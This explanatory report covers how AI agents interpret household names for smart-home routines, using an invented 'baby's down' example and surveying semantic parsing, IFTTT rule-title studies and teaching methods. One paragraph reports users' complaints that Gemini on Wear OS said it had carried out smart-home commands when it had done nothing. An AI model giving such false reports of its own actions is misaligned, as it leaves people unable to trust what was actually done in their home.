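# How AI agents turn users' personal names for routines into system actions

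## What is a personal name for a routine, and what must an agent do with it?

A routine is a set of actions on devices or apps that a person saves and runs as one. Its personal name is the word or phrase that the person or their household chose for it. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa run a saved routine when someone speaks its name. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It may also be given a name that nobody has saved, and must then work out what the speaker wants.

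In this report's running example, which is invented, two parents have saved a routine called "baby's down". It mutes the living-room speaker, dims the hall light to 10%, locks the front door and sets the heating to 20°C. The parents want their daughter to sleep, and they want to hear her if she stirs. They also assume that the baby monitor will stay audible, alarms will still sound, and the settings will hold until she wakes. They have never told the assistant any of this.

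### What the assistant stores and what it does not

The four device changes are the stored actions, the steps saved under the name. The purpose is the result the parents want, a sleeping child whom they can hear. The monitor, the alarms and "until she wakes" are unstated constraints. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) test agents on such constraints, which they describe as "requirements users expect but never explicitly state". In one example, a patient asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing the phone completely does what the patient asked, but may also block emergency contacts. Muting a speaker can similarly keep parents from hearing a baby monitor.

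Vendors define routines by their actions. Amazon's *Routines* (2023) calls them shortcuts that save customers from asking for each action separately, and Google's help page for its Home app calls them a series of actions. Google's app has separate entries for a routine's name and the spoken phrase that starts it, but if a user adds the phrase before typing a name, the phrase becomes the name. Google also separates Personal from Household Routines. Anyone in the home, including guests, can start most Household Routines, so a babysitter could say "baby's down" to start all four actions. If the mother had saved the routine as a Personal Routine, neither the babysitter nor the father could start it.

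*MIST* (2026), a project on speech assistants for smart homes, gives a simple example of such a record. Each routine has a name, a trigger, an optional condition (weekdays or weekends) and a list of actions. Each action specifies a device, one of its capabilities and a value. "Baby's down" fits easily, but the format has no field for the routine's purpose or for the monitor.

A record of this kind is a trigger-action rule, an automation of the form "if this happens, do that". *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024) adds that a condition connects the two parts, so the action follows only if the condition is true when the trigger occurs. In the example, the trigger is the spoken phrase, and the parents could add a condition such as "only after six". Writing such rules is a simple kind of end-user programming, in which people who are not programmers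 write automations. According to *InstructableCrowd* (2019), which let smartphone users create rules by conversation, the rule service IFTTT allowed only one trigger and one action per rule, so "baby's down" would have taken four rules. Alexa+ users can now describe aloud what should happen and when, according to Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*. The argument for having residents write their own rules is that they know their needs best. These parents know everything relevant about bedtime, but the rule format records only part of it.

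### From a phrase to a command

Grounding a name means mapping it to concrete actions, with their devices, settings and conditions. The difficulty depends on how much the user's words specify. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a test set for smart-home agents, distinguishes several ways of referring to a device. If the user says the device's name, the agent only has to recognize the speech. If the user says "Turn that off" while pointing, the agent must interpret the gesture, and for "Silence that humming noise" it must locate the sound.

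*Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) orders whole commands by how much they specify, from "turn on the kitchen light at 8am" through "lighten up the kitchen in the morning" to "help me wake up". "Baby's down" specifies even less. Unlike "help me wake up", it reports an event and doesn't state a goal, so the listener must already know the goal as well as the devices. The paper gives a similar example, "it's party time", which sets off lights and music on Alexa only if the user has hard-coded the response.

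The older technique for turning language into action is the semantic parser, a program that translates a sentence into a formal command a computer can run. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, defines the task as producing the desired action *y* from an utterance *x* in a context *c*. The parser first builds an intermediate expression *z*, called a logical form, and a separate component executes *z* in the context *c* to obtain *y*. For "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow", *z* is a call to the user's calendar. The method relies on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole expression follows from the meanings of its parts. It works for "Dim the hall light to 10%", which divides into a device, an operation and a value. But no grammar can derive locking the front door from the words in "Baby's down", so a parser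 can handle that phrase only if somebody writes a single dictionary entry for all of it.

Agents built on language models act through tool calls, which are structured requests for software or a device to do something. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how the application sends the model a list of available tools, the model returns a tool's name and arguments, and the application runs the tool and sends the result back to the model.

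An agent can therefore carry out "baby's down" in two ways. It can run the saved routine with one call, which requires it only to recognise the name because the 10% and 20°C settings are already stored. Or it can make four separate calls, for which it must supply or guess every setting. Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation platform, supports the single call by turning each saved script into a tool. Its guide *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* warns that without a good description the model cannot detect that the script exists or determine when to use it, so even a correctly saved routine needs a description as well as a name.

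### The task stated formally

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,100 test tasks in simulated homes, has a notation that needs only a little adapting. It writes the home at step *t* as *H*ₜ, which comprises the rooms, the devices, the location and current settings of each device, and the operations each one accepts. An action *a* changes the home according to a transition function *T*, so that *H*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*H*ₜ, *a*). For a personal name the task becomes:

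> Given a name *n*, a user *u*, the home's current state *H*₀ and a record of past interactions *M*, the agent must produce a sequence of actions *A* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) that achieves the purpose *G* and satisfies every constraint in the set *C* from the first action until the routine ends.

In Liang's terms, *n* is the utterance, and *u*, *H*₀ and *M* together make up the context. The user matters because two people may give one name to different routines. The state of the home matters because the door may already be locked, or because someone may have replaced the hall lamp with one that does not dim. The utterance, the user and the state of the home are often enough to interpret an ordinary command, but the meaning of a personal name is usually in *M*. *M* holds the saved routines and may also hold an episodic memory, the agent's stored record of particular past interactions, such as the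 evening when the mother explained what "baby's down" means.

The inputs don't include the purpose, *G*, or the constraints, *C*. The parents have these in mind, but the agent has to infer them from the name, the user, the home and the record. Later sections cover methods for this. Even when the agent knows *G*, its actions can only make sleep more likely, because no device setting makes a child sleep. A simulator that tracks lamps and thermostats also cannot confirm that the child is asleep.

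*SMH-Bench* counts a device-control task as successful when the final state meets the target and unrelated devices keep their settings. The second condition is a constraint that users leave unstated. Nobody who says "baby's down" adds that the dishwasher should be left alone. Checking the final state would still miss part of what these parents want. Suppose all four actions succeed at eight o'clock, but at ten an older schedule lowers the heating to 16°C. The run passes the check, yet the room gets cold while the child is asleep. King and colleagues distinguish immediate goals, which call for action now, from persistent goals, which call for an automation. "Baby's down" involves both, because its four actions happen immediately and their results must last for hours.

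*SMH-Bench* also accepts a clarifying question as a correct response when the instruction is too vague. It makes sense to allow this for personal names for routines too, so asking "Do you mean the bedtime routine?" before acting can be part of a correct answer.

### Five points of failure

Misgrounding means mapping a name to actions other than the ones its user meant. It explains some of the ways "baby's down" can fail, but an agent can also fail by doing nothing or by running exactly what the parents saved.

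1. The name is not found. The father says "she's down", the assistant searches for "baby's down", and the speaker goes on playing.
2. The agent guesses at an undefined name. In a house where nobody has saved the routine, it hears that a baby is asleep, switches off every light and starts white noise in the nursery.
3. The agent does not apply a meaning it knows. The mother explained the phrase last week and the explanation is on record, but tonight the agent replies that it is glad to hear it.
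4. The stored actions are wrong. While saving the routine the father picked the kitchen speaker by mistake, so every run faithfully mutes the wrong one.
5. A run breaks a constraint. All four actions go as planned, but the parents listen to the monitor through the living-room speaker, and the routine has just muted it.

### What a wrong run costs

If the hall light goes to 20% instead of 10%, somebody notices and turns it down, but other actions in the same routine deserve more care. Google's *Secondary User Verification* ranks actions by how much checking they need. To get a product certified, developers must require a PIN before a voice command unlocks a door, opens a garage, disarms an alarm or switches a camera on or off. They can have the assistant ask for a yes or no before it changes a thermostat or locks a door, and turning on a light needs no check. According to Google's help page,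 some actions are unavailable in routines because they require two-factor authentication.

This ranking suits the threat of an intruder better than a family evening. Locking counts as the safe direction, but it can lock out a father who has taken the rubbish out without his keys, so that he has to ring the doorbell. If the baby monitor is a camera, Google's rule requires a PIN to switch it off by voice, but the rule doesn't protect the speaker that carries its sound.

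Google describes automations as "for convenience only" and tells users not to create any that could cause injury if they fail to start or stop, as a nursery heater could if it stayed on. An agent would make a far worse mistake if it took the purpose of "baby's down" to be silence and muted the smoke alarm along with the speaker, because the error might do no harm for months, until there was a fire.

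How serious an error is depends partly on the damage and partly on whether anyone can reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The hall light can meet all three. But suppose the parents add a text message to the grandmother, which Google's routines can send, and the agent picks the wrong contact. The message fails the third requirement as soon as it arrives. The paper therefore puts disclosure in the last of its five classes, "irreversible", and changes of access and of physical state in the class before it, "hard to recover". Read literally, "hard to recover" would include a dimmed lamp as well as a door lock. Waghmare and Sufi developed the scheme for software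 tools such as file editors and databases, and for a home the three requirements are more useful than the classes.

The same action can also become harder to undo as time passes. For *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), Zhang, Schoop and colleagues held workshops with 12 experts on the consequences of actions in phone apps. The participants concluded that reversibility depends on timing, on the stage a process has reached and on what the reversal leaves behind. Some messaging apps let a sender retract a message for only about two minutes, and a recipient who has read it cannot "unsee" it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) instead assigns each action a reversibility class and treats the resulting ratio for a task as fixed by the available tools and known before the agent starts. This is convenient for planning, but the ratio would not distinguish a text sent ten seconds ago from one sent an hour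 ago.

Even a successful undo can do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it, the later edit was lost every time. They tested files on a computer, but the same problem arises in a home. If an agent returns all four devices to their eight o'clock settings, it also discards the change the mother made to the heating at nine. Some effects outside the devices also remain after an undo. If the agent turns the speaker up instead of muting it and wakes the baby, restoring the volume does not put the baby back to sleep.

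All of this assumes that someone knows about the error. McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, reported that dozens of people with smartwatches running Google's Wear OS complained in September 2026 that Gemini, Google's assistant, said it had carried out their smart home commands when it had done nothing. A user can see at once that a lamp hasn't changed, but a parent upstairs who hears that the front door is locked will probably not go down to check.

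## How much does a name reveal about the routine behind it?

If an agent has no saved routine or explanation for a personal name, it can infer the routine only from the words and the situation. How much the words reveal depends on how people choose names, which researchers have studied since the 1980s, first with computer commands and later with automation rules that people title and share online.

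### Many words for one command

Early computer users had to type the exact word a designer had picked for a command. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) examined how often people would think of that word unprompted, using the terms they came up with on their own in five domains. For text editing, researchers of the period had typists with no computer experience write instructions for someone else on correcting a sample text, then compared the words they used.

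The probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20 in every domain. In *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, Brennan (1996) gives the range for commands as 0.07 to 0.18 and notes that people might try "delete", "erase", "kill", "omit", "destroy" or "trash" to remove a file.

If a share *p*ᵢ of people prefer word *i*, two people picked at random agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢ². A designer and a new user are two such people, so this sum is also the chance that the user's first attempt works. If that chance is 0.07 to 0.18, the first attempt fails 82% to 93% of the time, close to the 80% to 90% failure rate that Furnas and colleagues report for systems with one designer-chosen word per command.

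Their remedy was unlimited aliasing, in which the system accepts every word people try and links each one to the commands they mean by it. In a passage of the paper that the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes, they report that rich alias lists raise success rates by a factor of three to five. But the lists have to be long. According to Brennan, even 20 synonyms for a single command raised the match rate to only about 80%.

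Aliases help a system that knows its commands and needs to recognise more words for them, but an agent given an undefined "baby's down" has the words and needs to find the actions. Brennan cites another result from the same experiments that shows how little the words may reveal. In an application with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time. Random guessing would give 4%, so the shared word carried some information, but not much. The meaning of "movie night" probably varies across households in the same way. One family might dim the lamps, while another mostly wants the phones silenced.

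The two results conflict when many people share a system, because any alias added for one command may be somebody's word for a different one. The risk is smaller inside a single home. The father's "she's down" can be added as an alias alongside "baby's down", as long as nobody in the family uses it for something else.

### Names that two people settle between them

People who talk to each other regularly have much less trouble, and Brennan's experiments with the psychologist Herbert Clark help explain why. Pairs of participants who could not see each other had identical sets of picture cards and had to put them in the same order by talking. At first the set contained one dog, one fish, one shoe and one car, so "the fish" was enough. Then the experimenters added more dogs, fish, shoes and cars, and the pairs needed longer terms such as "the rainbow fish". Finally, the experimenters brought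 back the original set.

Speakers used exactly the same term as in the crowded rounds 46 to 52% of the time, even though a shorter one such as "the fish" would now have been enough and an average of 11 references to other objects had come in between. This is a low estimate, because the strict scoring did not count "the big red dog with the tongue" as a repeat of "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out". Pairs who had played four crowded rounds kept their terms more often than pairs who had played one. People in separate conversations chose the same term for the same object only 10% of the time.

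Brennan and Clark call the agreement behind such a term a conceptual pact, and the process of settling on the term lexical entrainment. A pact is specific to the people who made it. When the experimenters gave some speakers a new partner for the final rounds, those speakers were more likely than speakers who kept the same partner to go back to the plain word. One speaker began describing "a fish with different colors", the new partner interrupted with "yeah", and the pair said "fish" from then on.

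Pacts also get shorter with use. "The rainbow fish with the curved back" may become "the rainbow fish". "Baby's down" could easily have started as a whole sentence about the lights, the door and the noise. The short form works between the parents because both of them heard the long one, but an agent that joins the household a year later hears only the short form. The agent also has less help than the newcomer in the experiment, who had the same cards as a partner willing to adjust. A parent at the nursery door may not think to adjust for a smart speaker.

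People do adapt to computers in another way, by adopting the computer's words. Brennan and other colleagues ran two experiments in which a hidden person played the part of a database system. If a user asked what "college" somebody attended, the system either used the word "school" in its answer or first asked whether the user meant "school". After the explicit question, users adopted the system's word at the next opportunity 94% of the time in text and 88% in speech. After the silent substitution, they did so 37% of the time in text and 58% in speech, even though their own word had worked. An assistant that calls the routine "bedtime" in its replies may therefore change what the family calls it.

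Brennan suggested, as something to try, that a system keep a record of the terms and meanings it has used with each person and retrieve it when that person starts a new conversation. She warned that strategies taken from human conversation might not work with machines. In the previous section's notation, this record would be part of *M*, the agent's record of past interactions. Without it, an agent has to interpret each name without knowing how the user has used it before.

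### How strangers read the titles of other people's rules

The rule service IFTTT provides a large record of how well strangers can infer a routine from its name. Its users build a trigger-action rule by choosing from menus, then write a short title for it and publish it for others to copy. Each rule has four slots: the trigger channel (the device or service where something happens), the trigger function (the event there), the action channel (where the response takes place) and the action function (the response itself). For the title "Autosave your Instagram photos to Dropbox", the slots are Instagram, "Any new photo by you", Dropbox and "Add file from URL".

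In *Language to Code*, Quirk, Mooney and Galley (2015) collected 114,408 of these rules with their titles. The rules drew on 552 trigger functions and 229 action functions, which allow 126,408 pairings. The researchers call the titles "descriptions" and wanted to train semantic parsers on them, but they point out that users wrote the titles after finishing the rules, which is the wrong order for this purpose. That order makes the data useful here, because people often decide what a household routine does before they name it.

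Some of the titles are informative, and others are hardly titles. The rule titled "Park in garage when snow tomorrow" sends a text message when the forecast calls for snow. A rule that answers an email with an email is titled "Endless loop!", and another rule is titled "2Mrl14".

Quirk and colleagues tested how much a human reader could recover from a title by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five workers saw each of 4,294 test titles and tried to pick the trigger and the action from menus, with the option to mark a title as unintelligible or not English. The majority's choice matched the whole rule for 22.6% of the titles. That figure rose to 41.5% for the 2,262 titles that remained after excluding those most workers had marked as unintelligible or not English. At least one of the five workers found the right rule for only 59.4% of these remaining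 titles.

Part of the shortfall is harmless. "Notify me if it rains" does not specify whether the user wants an email, a text or a phone notification, and a worker who picked the wrong one still understood the request. IFTTT also had separate channels for two brands of smart light, so a worker could get everything right except the brand.

*Interactive Semantic Parsing for If-Then Recipes via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) later used the workers' answers to sort the test set by how clear the titles were. A title counted as clear for a slot if at least three of the five workers had filled that slot correctly. Of the titles of the 3,870 rules still online, 727 were clear for all four slots, 1,271 were vague for one or two, and 1,872 for three or four.

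The often-repeated figure that 80% of the titles are ambiguous comes from this sorting, and it probably overstates the ambiguity. Workers were told to build rules only for English titles, so a Portuguese title that plainly asks for Instagram photos to go to Dropbox would count as vague. About 13% of the original test titles were not in English, by the workers' majority vote. The sorting therefore measures whether American crowd workers could recover the rule, and a title can fail that test even if its author's friends would understand it.

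One of Yao and colleagues' examples, "record to evernote", is a vague title for a simple rule. When the user likes a tweet, the rule saves a link to it in Evernote, a note-taking app. The title identifies the action channel, Evernote, but not the trigger channel, because it doesn't mention tweets and "record" could equally refer to a phone call, a run or a song. Without the trigger channel, the reader can't work out the trigger function either. The action function is only partly clear, since the reader can tell that something should go into a note but not whether to create a new note or add to an old one. The same rule also appears in the paper as "Create a link note on Evernote for my liked tweets", from which anyone could identify both channels and both functions. Since the routine is the same, the difference comes entirely from the wording of the titles.

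### Parsers that read a title once

For several years these titles were a standard test for semantic parsers, and the latent attention parser was among the best. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Latent Attention For If-Then Program Synthesis*, designed it to handle a problem with word order. A parser that weighs each word by itself cannot distinguish between titles that use nearly the same words to describe different routines. Instagram is the trigger in "Autosave Instagram photos to your Dropbox folder", but it is the action in "Post photos in your Dropbox folder to Instagram".

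Their parser weighs the words in two steps. It first gives every word *i* a latent weight *l*ᵢ, which tends to be high for words that mark the structure of the sentence, such as "to". Each word also has its own column of weights *A*ᵢ, which indicates where in the sentence to look if that word matters. The parser adds up the columns in proportion to the latent weights:

> *w* = Σ *l*ᵢ*A*ᵢ

The result *w* is the final weight on each word. The parser combines the words according to *w* and picks the most probable function, which also determines the channel because each function belongs to only one. It does this separately for the trigger and the action. For the title "Instagram > flickr", the ">" received a latent weight of 0.81. The trigger weights then correctly fell mainly on "Instagram" and the action weights on "flickr".

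The method finds the words that matter if the title contains them. Given "Download any photos of me to dropbox", a simple version of the parser chose new photos on an Android phone as the trigger. The correct trigger was being tagged in a photo on Facebook, which a person might infer from "of me", but this version gave those two words weights of 0.01 and 0.007. A fuller version, which reads each word with its neighbours, got this title right.

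Chen and colleagues report that a combination of several such parsers filled all the slots correctly for 87.5% of the test titles, and a single one for 82.4%. But they scored only 584 titles, the ones for which at least three workers had recovered the rule. Yao and colleagues ran a single parser of this design on the whole test set:

| Titles | Number | Share of test set | Whole rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
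| Clear in all four slots | 727 | 18.8% | 80.1% |
| Vague in one or two slots | 1,271 | 32.8% | 43.6% |
| Vague in three or four slots | 1,872 | 48.4% | 16.6% |
| All | 3,870 | 100% | 37.4% |

For "record to evernote", the parser filled one of the four slots correctly. It chose a voicemail as the trigger, presumably because of the word "record", and adding to an existing note as the action. Yao and colleagues responded by building a parser that asks the user for the missing information.

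They name three earlier papers, including the latent attention paper, that reported scores only on the clear fifth. Those scores are nearly worthless as evidence about names, because the selection removes exactly the titles whose writers left something out, though it is reasonable not to blame a parser for failing where people fail. Dalal and Galbraith (2020) followed the same convention in *Evaluating Seq2Seq Learning Models for If-Then Program Synthesis*, which left them with 554 of the original 4,294 test titles. Their three models got between 52% and 55% of these rules right. The same models got 85 to 94% right on rules from Zapier, a similar service whose titles and descriptions they found more consistent and better written. The two services differ in other ways too, so careful wording may not account for all of the gap.

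A parser can guess a popular rule correctly even when the title reveals nothing, which may explain how one recovered 16.6% of the vaguest titles. It had been trained on hundreds of thousands of rules and could fall back on what people usually build, whereas the workers had no background in IFTTT. The ten most common pairings of trigger and action accounted for 14% of the rules that Quirk and colleagues collected, and the top hundred for 37%. Their own best parser also beat the workers' majority vote on the full test set, at 34.5% to 22.6%.

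None of these scores include the settings, such as which folder or what temperature. When Quirk and colleagues required a parser to reproduce the entire rule with its settings, almost every method scored zero. Chen and colleagues predicted settings best by ignoring the title. Once their parser had chosen a function, it filled in the value that users of that function chose most often, and this beat all the earlier methods. For the parents' hall light, the same approach would produce the most common brightness, which would match the 10% they want only by coincidence.

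### Language models on the same kind of task

Language models have now replaced these parsers, since they can interpret a title without any training on IFTTT rules. In *FARM*, Badalov and Yoon (2026) tested a system built on a language model. A search step first narrows 1,724 trigger functions and 1,287 action functions to five candidates each. Granite 4.0, a small IBM model, then chooses one of the 25 possible pairs and fills in its settings. The system found the correct pair for 81% of clear requests, 70% of requests for rarely used functions and 62% of vague ones.

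The drop from 81% to 62% is much smaller than the one in the table above, but the two are not directly comparable. Badalov and Yoon used newer rules and their own test sets, and their example of a vague request, "track my fitness stuff", at least mentions fitness. On their data, the latent attention parser got only 24% of the clear requests right, even though it had to identify only the services and not the functions. Their own system scored 79% on that easier version of the task, two points below its score on the harder one. Both scores cannot be right if they cover the same requests, because a correct function always belongs to the correct service. An error of that size probably doesn't change the main result.

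How the system handles missing information is more informative than the percentages. In a worked example, the user asks for the light to turn green if a stock price rises. The system selects a suitable trigger and action, then sets the colour to green and the light to "Living room", which the user never mentioned. Its checking step approves the rule because every required field has a value. Badalov and Yoon also note that the system can't yet handle requests with more than one intent, such as turning off the lights and locking the door, and "Baby's down" would need four actions at once.

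Much stronger models now exist and would misread fewer titles, but they still could not infer "tweet" from "record to evernote". If two people give that title to different rules, no person or model reading only the title can get both right. The IFTTT test cannot measure how often this happens, because Quirk and colleagues kept only one rule for each distinct title, assuming that most duplicates were copies.

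### From public titles to private names

Private names plausibly reveal even less than IFTTT titles, though none of these studies tested this. IFTTT users wrote their titles for strangers who might want to copy the rule, and the strangers usually could not reconstruct it. A parent naming a routine for the family can expect everyone in the household to know what the phrase is for. Brennan and Clark's results offer mixed support. Their speakers chose plainer words for a newcomer than for an established partner, but those words were also less specific. The newcomer heard "fish", while the established partner heard a longer, more specific term.

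An agent may also have trouble with a name like "baby's down" because the name identifies the occasion for the routine but leaves out every action. The agent already has that information about the occasion, because somebody has just spoken. By contrast, Dalal and Galbraith noticed that IFTTT and Zapier users describe the action more explicitly than the trigger.

A household assistant, however, has advantages that no IFTTT parser had. The spoken name is the trigger, so two of the four slots are already filled. The assistant also knows which brand of light the family owns and which phone should get a notification, which would have settled many of the cases where the crowd workers picked an equivalent service. If the routine is already saved, the agent only has to choose from a short list. Identifying one of a dozen saved routines takes about four yes-or-no questions, compared with about 17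 for one of 126,408 equally likely pairings.

Knowing the home gives an agent only limited help with a name that nobody has saved. A routine can include any combination of devices, and a home with 20 of them has more than a million combinations, even before counting settings. Common sense will exclude most of these, but the chance of a mistake also grows with each action in the routine. Badalov and Yoon's system chose the right action for 72% of vague requests. If an agent had the same chance on each of the four actions in "baby's down", and the errors were independent, it would get all four right about 27% of the time.

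Past behaviour can fill part of the gap. *EdgeWisePersona* (2025) tested whether language models could reconstruct people's smart-home routines from their earlier interactions. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each identified more than 90% of the triggers. On the complete set of actions, Gemini reached only about 45% and GPT-4o 36%, and most of the small models that might run on a home device almost never got a full set right. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But an agent could still learn from a month of these parents' evenings that something happens at about eight o'clock and be wrong about whether the front door is part of it.

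## How can a user teach an agent what a name means?

Users who don't want the agent to guess what a name means can define it in words the agent already understands, or carry out the steps once while the agent records them. They can also combine the two in a conversation, with the agent asking about anything it hasn't understood. Researchers built and tested systems for all three methods between 2016 and 2020, and products released in 2026 use many of the same ideas.

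### Defining a name in words the system knows

The largest of these tests used Voxelurn, a program in which people type commands to build structures from coloured blocks (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017, *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*). Voxelurn starts with a core language of fewer than 100 grammar rules. Core commands can add blocks, select them by colour or position, and repeat other commands. For example, "repeat 3 [add red top]" stacks three red blocks.

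A definition in Voxelurn has a head, the new phrase, and a body, the sequence of commands that defines it. When a user types a phrase, the system looks for possible interpretations and lets the user choose among their results. If it finds none, or the user rejects them all, it prompts the user for a body. The user must also define any line of the body that the system can't interpret, until everything is defined in terms of the core language.

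The paper's example is "add palm tree", which is defined in three lines, none of them in the core language. "Brown trunk height 3" means "add brown top 3 times", which means "repeat 3 [add brown top]". "Go to top of tree" selects the highest brown block. "Add leaves here" uses another new phrase to select all four sides, then adds green. In the same way, the mother could define "baby's down" as "settle downstairs, lock up, heating to 20", then explain that "settle downstairs" means muting the speaker and dimming the hall light. She could reuse "settle downstairs" when she defines "movie night".

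Some lines have more than one reading. "Move forward" could mean moving a block or only moving the selection, so the user has to pick one before the line goes into a definition. If three lines each kept two readings, the new phrase would have eight. Users can also carry out a series of commands first and name it afterwards, which would suit a parent who has just done everything by hand.

### From one example to a general rule

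Programmers who write a function declare which parts of it can vary. Voxelurn's users simply typed an example with particular values, and the system worked out what could change. Suppose a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The system looks for pieces of the head that have the same meaning as pieces of the body, and finds "red", "top" and "3". It replaces them with their categories, colour (*C*), direction (*D*) and number (*N*), to produce a rule:

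> "add *C* *D* times *N*" means repeat *N* [add *C* *D*]

"Add blue left times 5" now works, although nobody has defined it. The whole command "add red top" also appears in both the head and the body. If the system replaces that with the category for actions, *A*, it gets a much broader rule:

> "*A* times *N*" means repeat *N* [*A*]

Broad rules are useful but riskier. For example, a user might define "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red". If the system replaced the largest matching piece, "add red left", with a variable, it would learn that "*A* and here" means "*A*; add red". Someone who then typed "add blue left and here" would get a blue block on the left and a red one here. The correct rule replaces only "red" and "left" with variables. Voxelurn therefore learns both a cautious version of each definition, in which only colours, numbers and directions vary, and the version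 that its current model scores highest. A rule that often generalises badly should lose weight as users reject its results.

The scores also depend on who is typing. For a phrase *x* from user *u*, the probability of a particular reading *d* is

> *p*(*d* | *x*, *u*) ∝ exp(*θ* · *φ*(*d*, *x*, *u*))

Here *φ* is a list of features of the reading, such as who wrote the rules it uses and whether that person is the current user. The weights *θ* determine how much each feature counts, and the system adjusts them whenever a user chooses a result. Two people who share the system, such as parents with different ideas of "movie night", can therefore get different readings of the same phrase.

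This generalisation would not help with "Baby's down", because no part of the phrase can vary. Voxelurn's users also mostly gave whole objects fixed names, such as "dancer". A phrase like "hall light 10 for bedtime" would generalise, because a user could change the number.

### How the builders used their own language

Wang and colleagues recruited users on Mechanical Turk. Seventy workers qualified by copying a target structure exactly, which ensured that they knew some of the core language, and 42 of them went on to build whatever they liked. Over three days, they made 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, with an average of 6.5 commands per body and a maximum of 96. They all taught the same system, so each could use the others' definitions. Taught language made up 72.9% of all the commands users accepted and 85.9% of the last 10,000.

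People clearly preferred the taught language once it existed. But the 85.9% describes what they chose to type, not how often the system understood them. Users accepted only 36,589 of the 64,075 commands they tried, or 57%. The researchers also paid bonuses to workers whose definitions other people used, an incentive families don't have. Some definitions did not generalise as intended, such as "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here", where the values in the head did not match those in the body.

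Users could define almost anything, but the researchers prevented them from redefining the core language. Without that protection, they report, ambiguities "propagated uncontrollably" once "red" could mean many colours. Every phrase that contained "red" became ambiguous, and so did every phrase defined in terms of those. The protection also ensured that users always had a set of exact commands to fall back on. The same problem can arise at home. If the father teaches the assistant that "off" means "dim to 5%" because he likes a night light, "everything off" will leave the lamps on. He can safely give "baby's down" any meaning he likes, because no other command depends on it.

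The drawback of an exact core language is that somebody has to learn it. In *CONVO*, Van Brummelen, Weng and colleagues (2020) tested a voice programming system that accepted "create a program" but not "I want to make a game". The Voxelurn workers had to pass a test before they could build freely, and few parents would take a test to set up a bedtime routine.

### Showing the steps once

Programming by demonstration requires no special vocabulary, because the user performs the task in the usual way while the system records it. *Towards A Virtual Assistant That Can Be Taught New Tasks* (Melamed and Niraula, 2016) describes Helpa, a system that learns from one command and one demonstration. In the paper's example, the user types "When does KLM flight 213 land?", opens a flight website, picks KLM from a menu, enters 213 in a box and clicks a button. The recorder saves each action and any value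 the user entered.

Helpa then checks which recorded values also appear in the command. "KLM" and "213" do, so it treats them as variables. The website's address does not, so it stays fixed. Helpa saves the command as a template, "When does *X*₁ flight *X*₂ land?", and the recording as a program with gaps in the menu and the text box. It also saves which variable fills each gap. If the user later types "When does United flight 555 land?", Helpa can run the task without another demonstration. The method is similar to how Voxelurn matches head and body, except that a recording replaces the body.

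Helpa matches text only literally, so a user who has taught it "Find" can't say "Search for", and the date "April 4, 2016" doesn't match "04/04/16". Its programs can't contain conditions or loops. Ten people tried the system on ten websites, with a median success rate of 85%, and once they were used to it, a lesson took about 42 seconds. All ten were experienced programmers, so non-programmers would probably be slower. Melamed and Niraula chose programmers because they could not think of a way to explain the system's limitations without programming concepts.

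"Baby's down" contains none of the recorded values, so Helpa would store it as one fixed phrase with four fixed actions. If the father said "she's down", Helpa would not find a match, but it would respond with a list of commands it knows, starting with the most similar.

The more serious problem is that a recording doesn't include the user's reasons. Suppose the mother sets the hall light to 10% during her demonstration. She may have chosen 10% because a brighter light wakes her daughter, or because she needs enough light to find the stairs. If somebody later replaces the lamp with one that does not dim, the agent should turn it off in the first case and on in the second, but it can't tell from the recording which reason she had.

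A recording also captures only what the user does. If the front door is already locked when the mother demonstrates the routine, she has no reason to lock it, and the saved routine will lack that step. If she deliberately leaves the baby monitor on, the recording will be the same as if she had never thought about it.

### What people leave out when they explain

People who teach in words can give reasons that a recording can't, but they also leave things out, sometimes even the fact that they are teaching. In *At Your Command!*, Weigelt, Steurer and Tichy (2020) asked 870 people, most of them without programming experience, to teach a household robot to greet someone, make coffee, serve drinks and set a table. The researchers gave examples and stressed that each answer should make clear that the robot was to learn a new skill. Even so, 37% of the 3,168 usable answers only listed steps.

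One such answer reads in full, "Look directly at the person. Wave your hand. Say 'hello'." A robot could not tell from this whether to greet someone now or remember the steps for later, and it would have no name to save them under. Similarly, if a parent says "Mute the speaker, dim the hall, lock the front door", an assistant will reasonably do those things without learning a routine.

The other 63% gave some sign that they were teaching, often by putting "you have to" between the name and the steps, as in "Making coffee means you have to press the red button". The name could come at the beginning, the end or both, sometimes in different words. Weigelt and colleagues counted doubtful answers as only lists of steps, so 37% is a high estimate. Their participants typed about an imaginary robot in a kitchen, and people speaking to a device in their own home may behave differently.

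An agent can avoid being left without a name for a routine by asking the user to define a phrase it didn't understand. In Voxelurn, the name was usually the phrase the system had just failed to understand. *Interactive Teaching for Conversational AI* (Ping, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar process for voice assistants at Amazon. One model finds the part of a request that the assistant couldn't interpret, and the assistant asks, "Can you teach me what you mean by", followed by that phrase. Other models extract a definition from the answer, decide whether to ask again, and save the result for later.

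A user asked to define a colour might answer unclearly, by naming red and then adding that orange might be fine too. Another might ignore the question and ask about the weather. Some definitions make sense to a person but don't correspond to anything the assistant can do. The system also has to recognise when asking for a definition would be pointless, as when somebody says "set the lights to, never mind".

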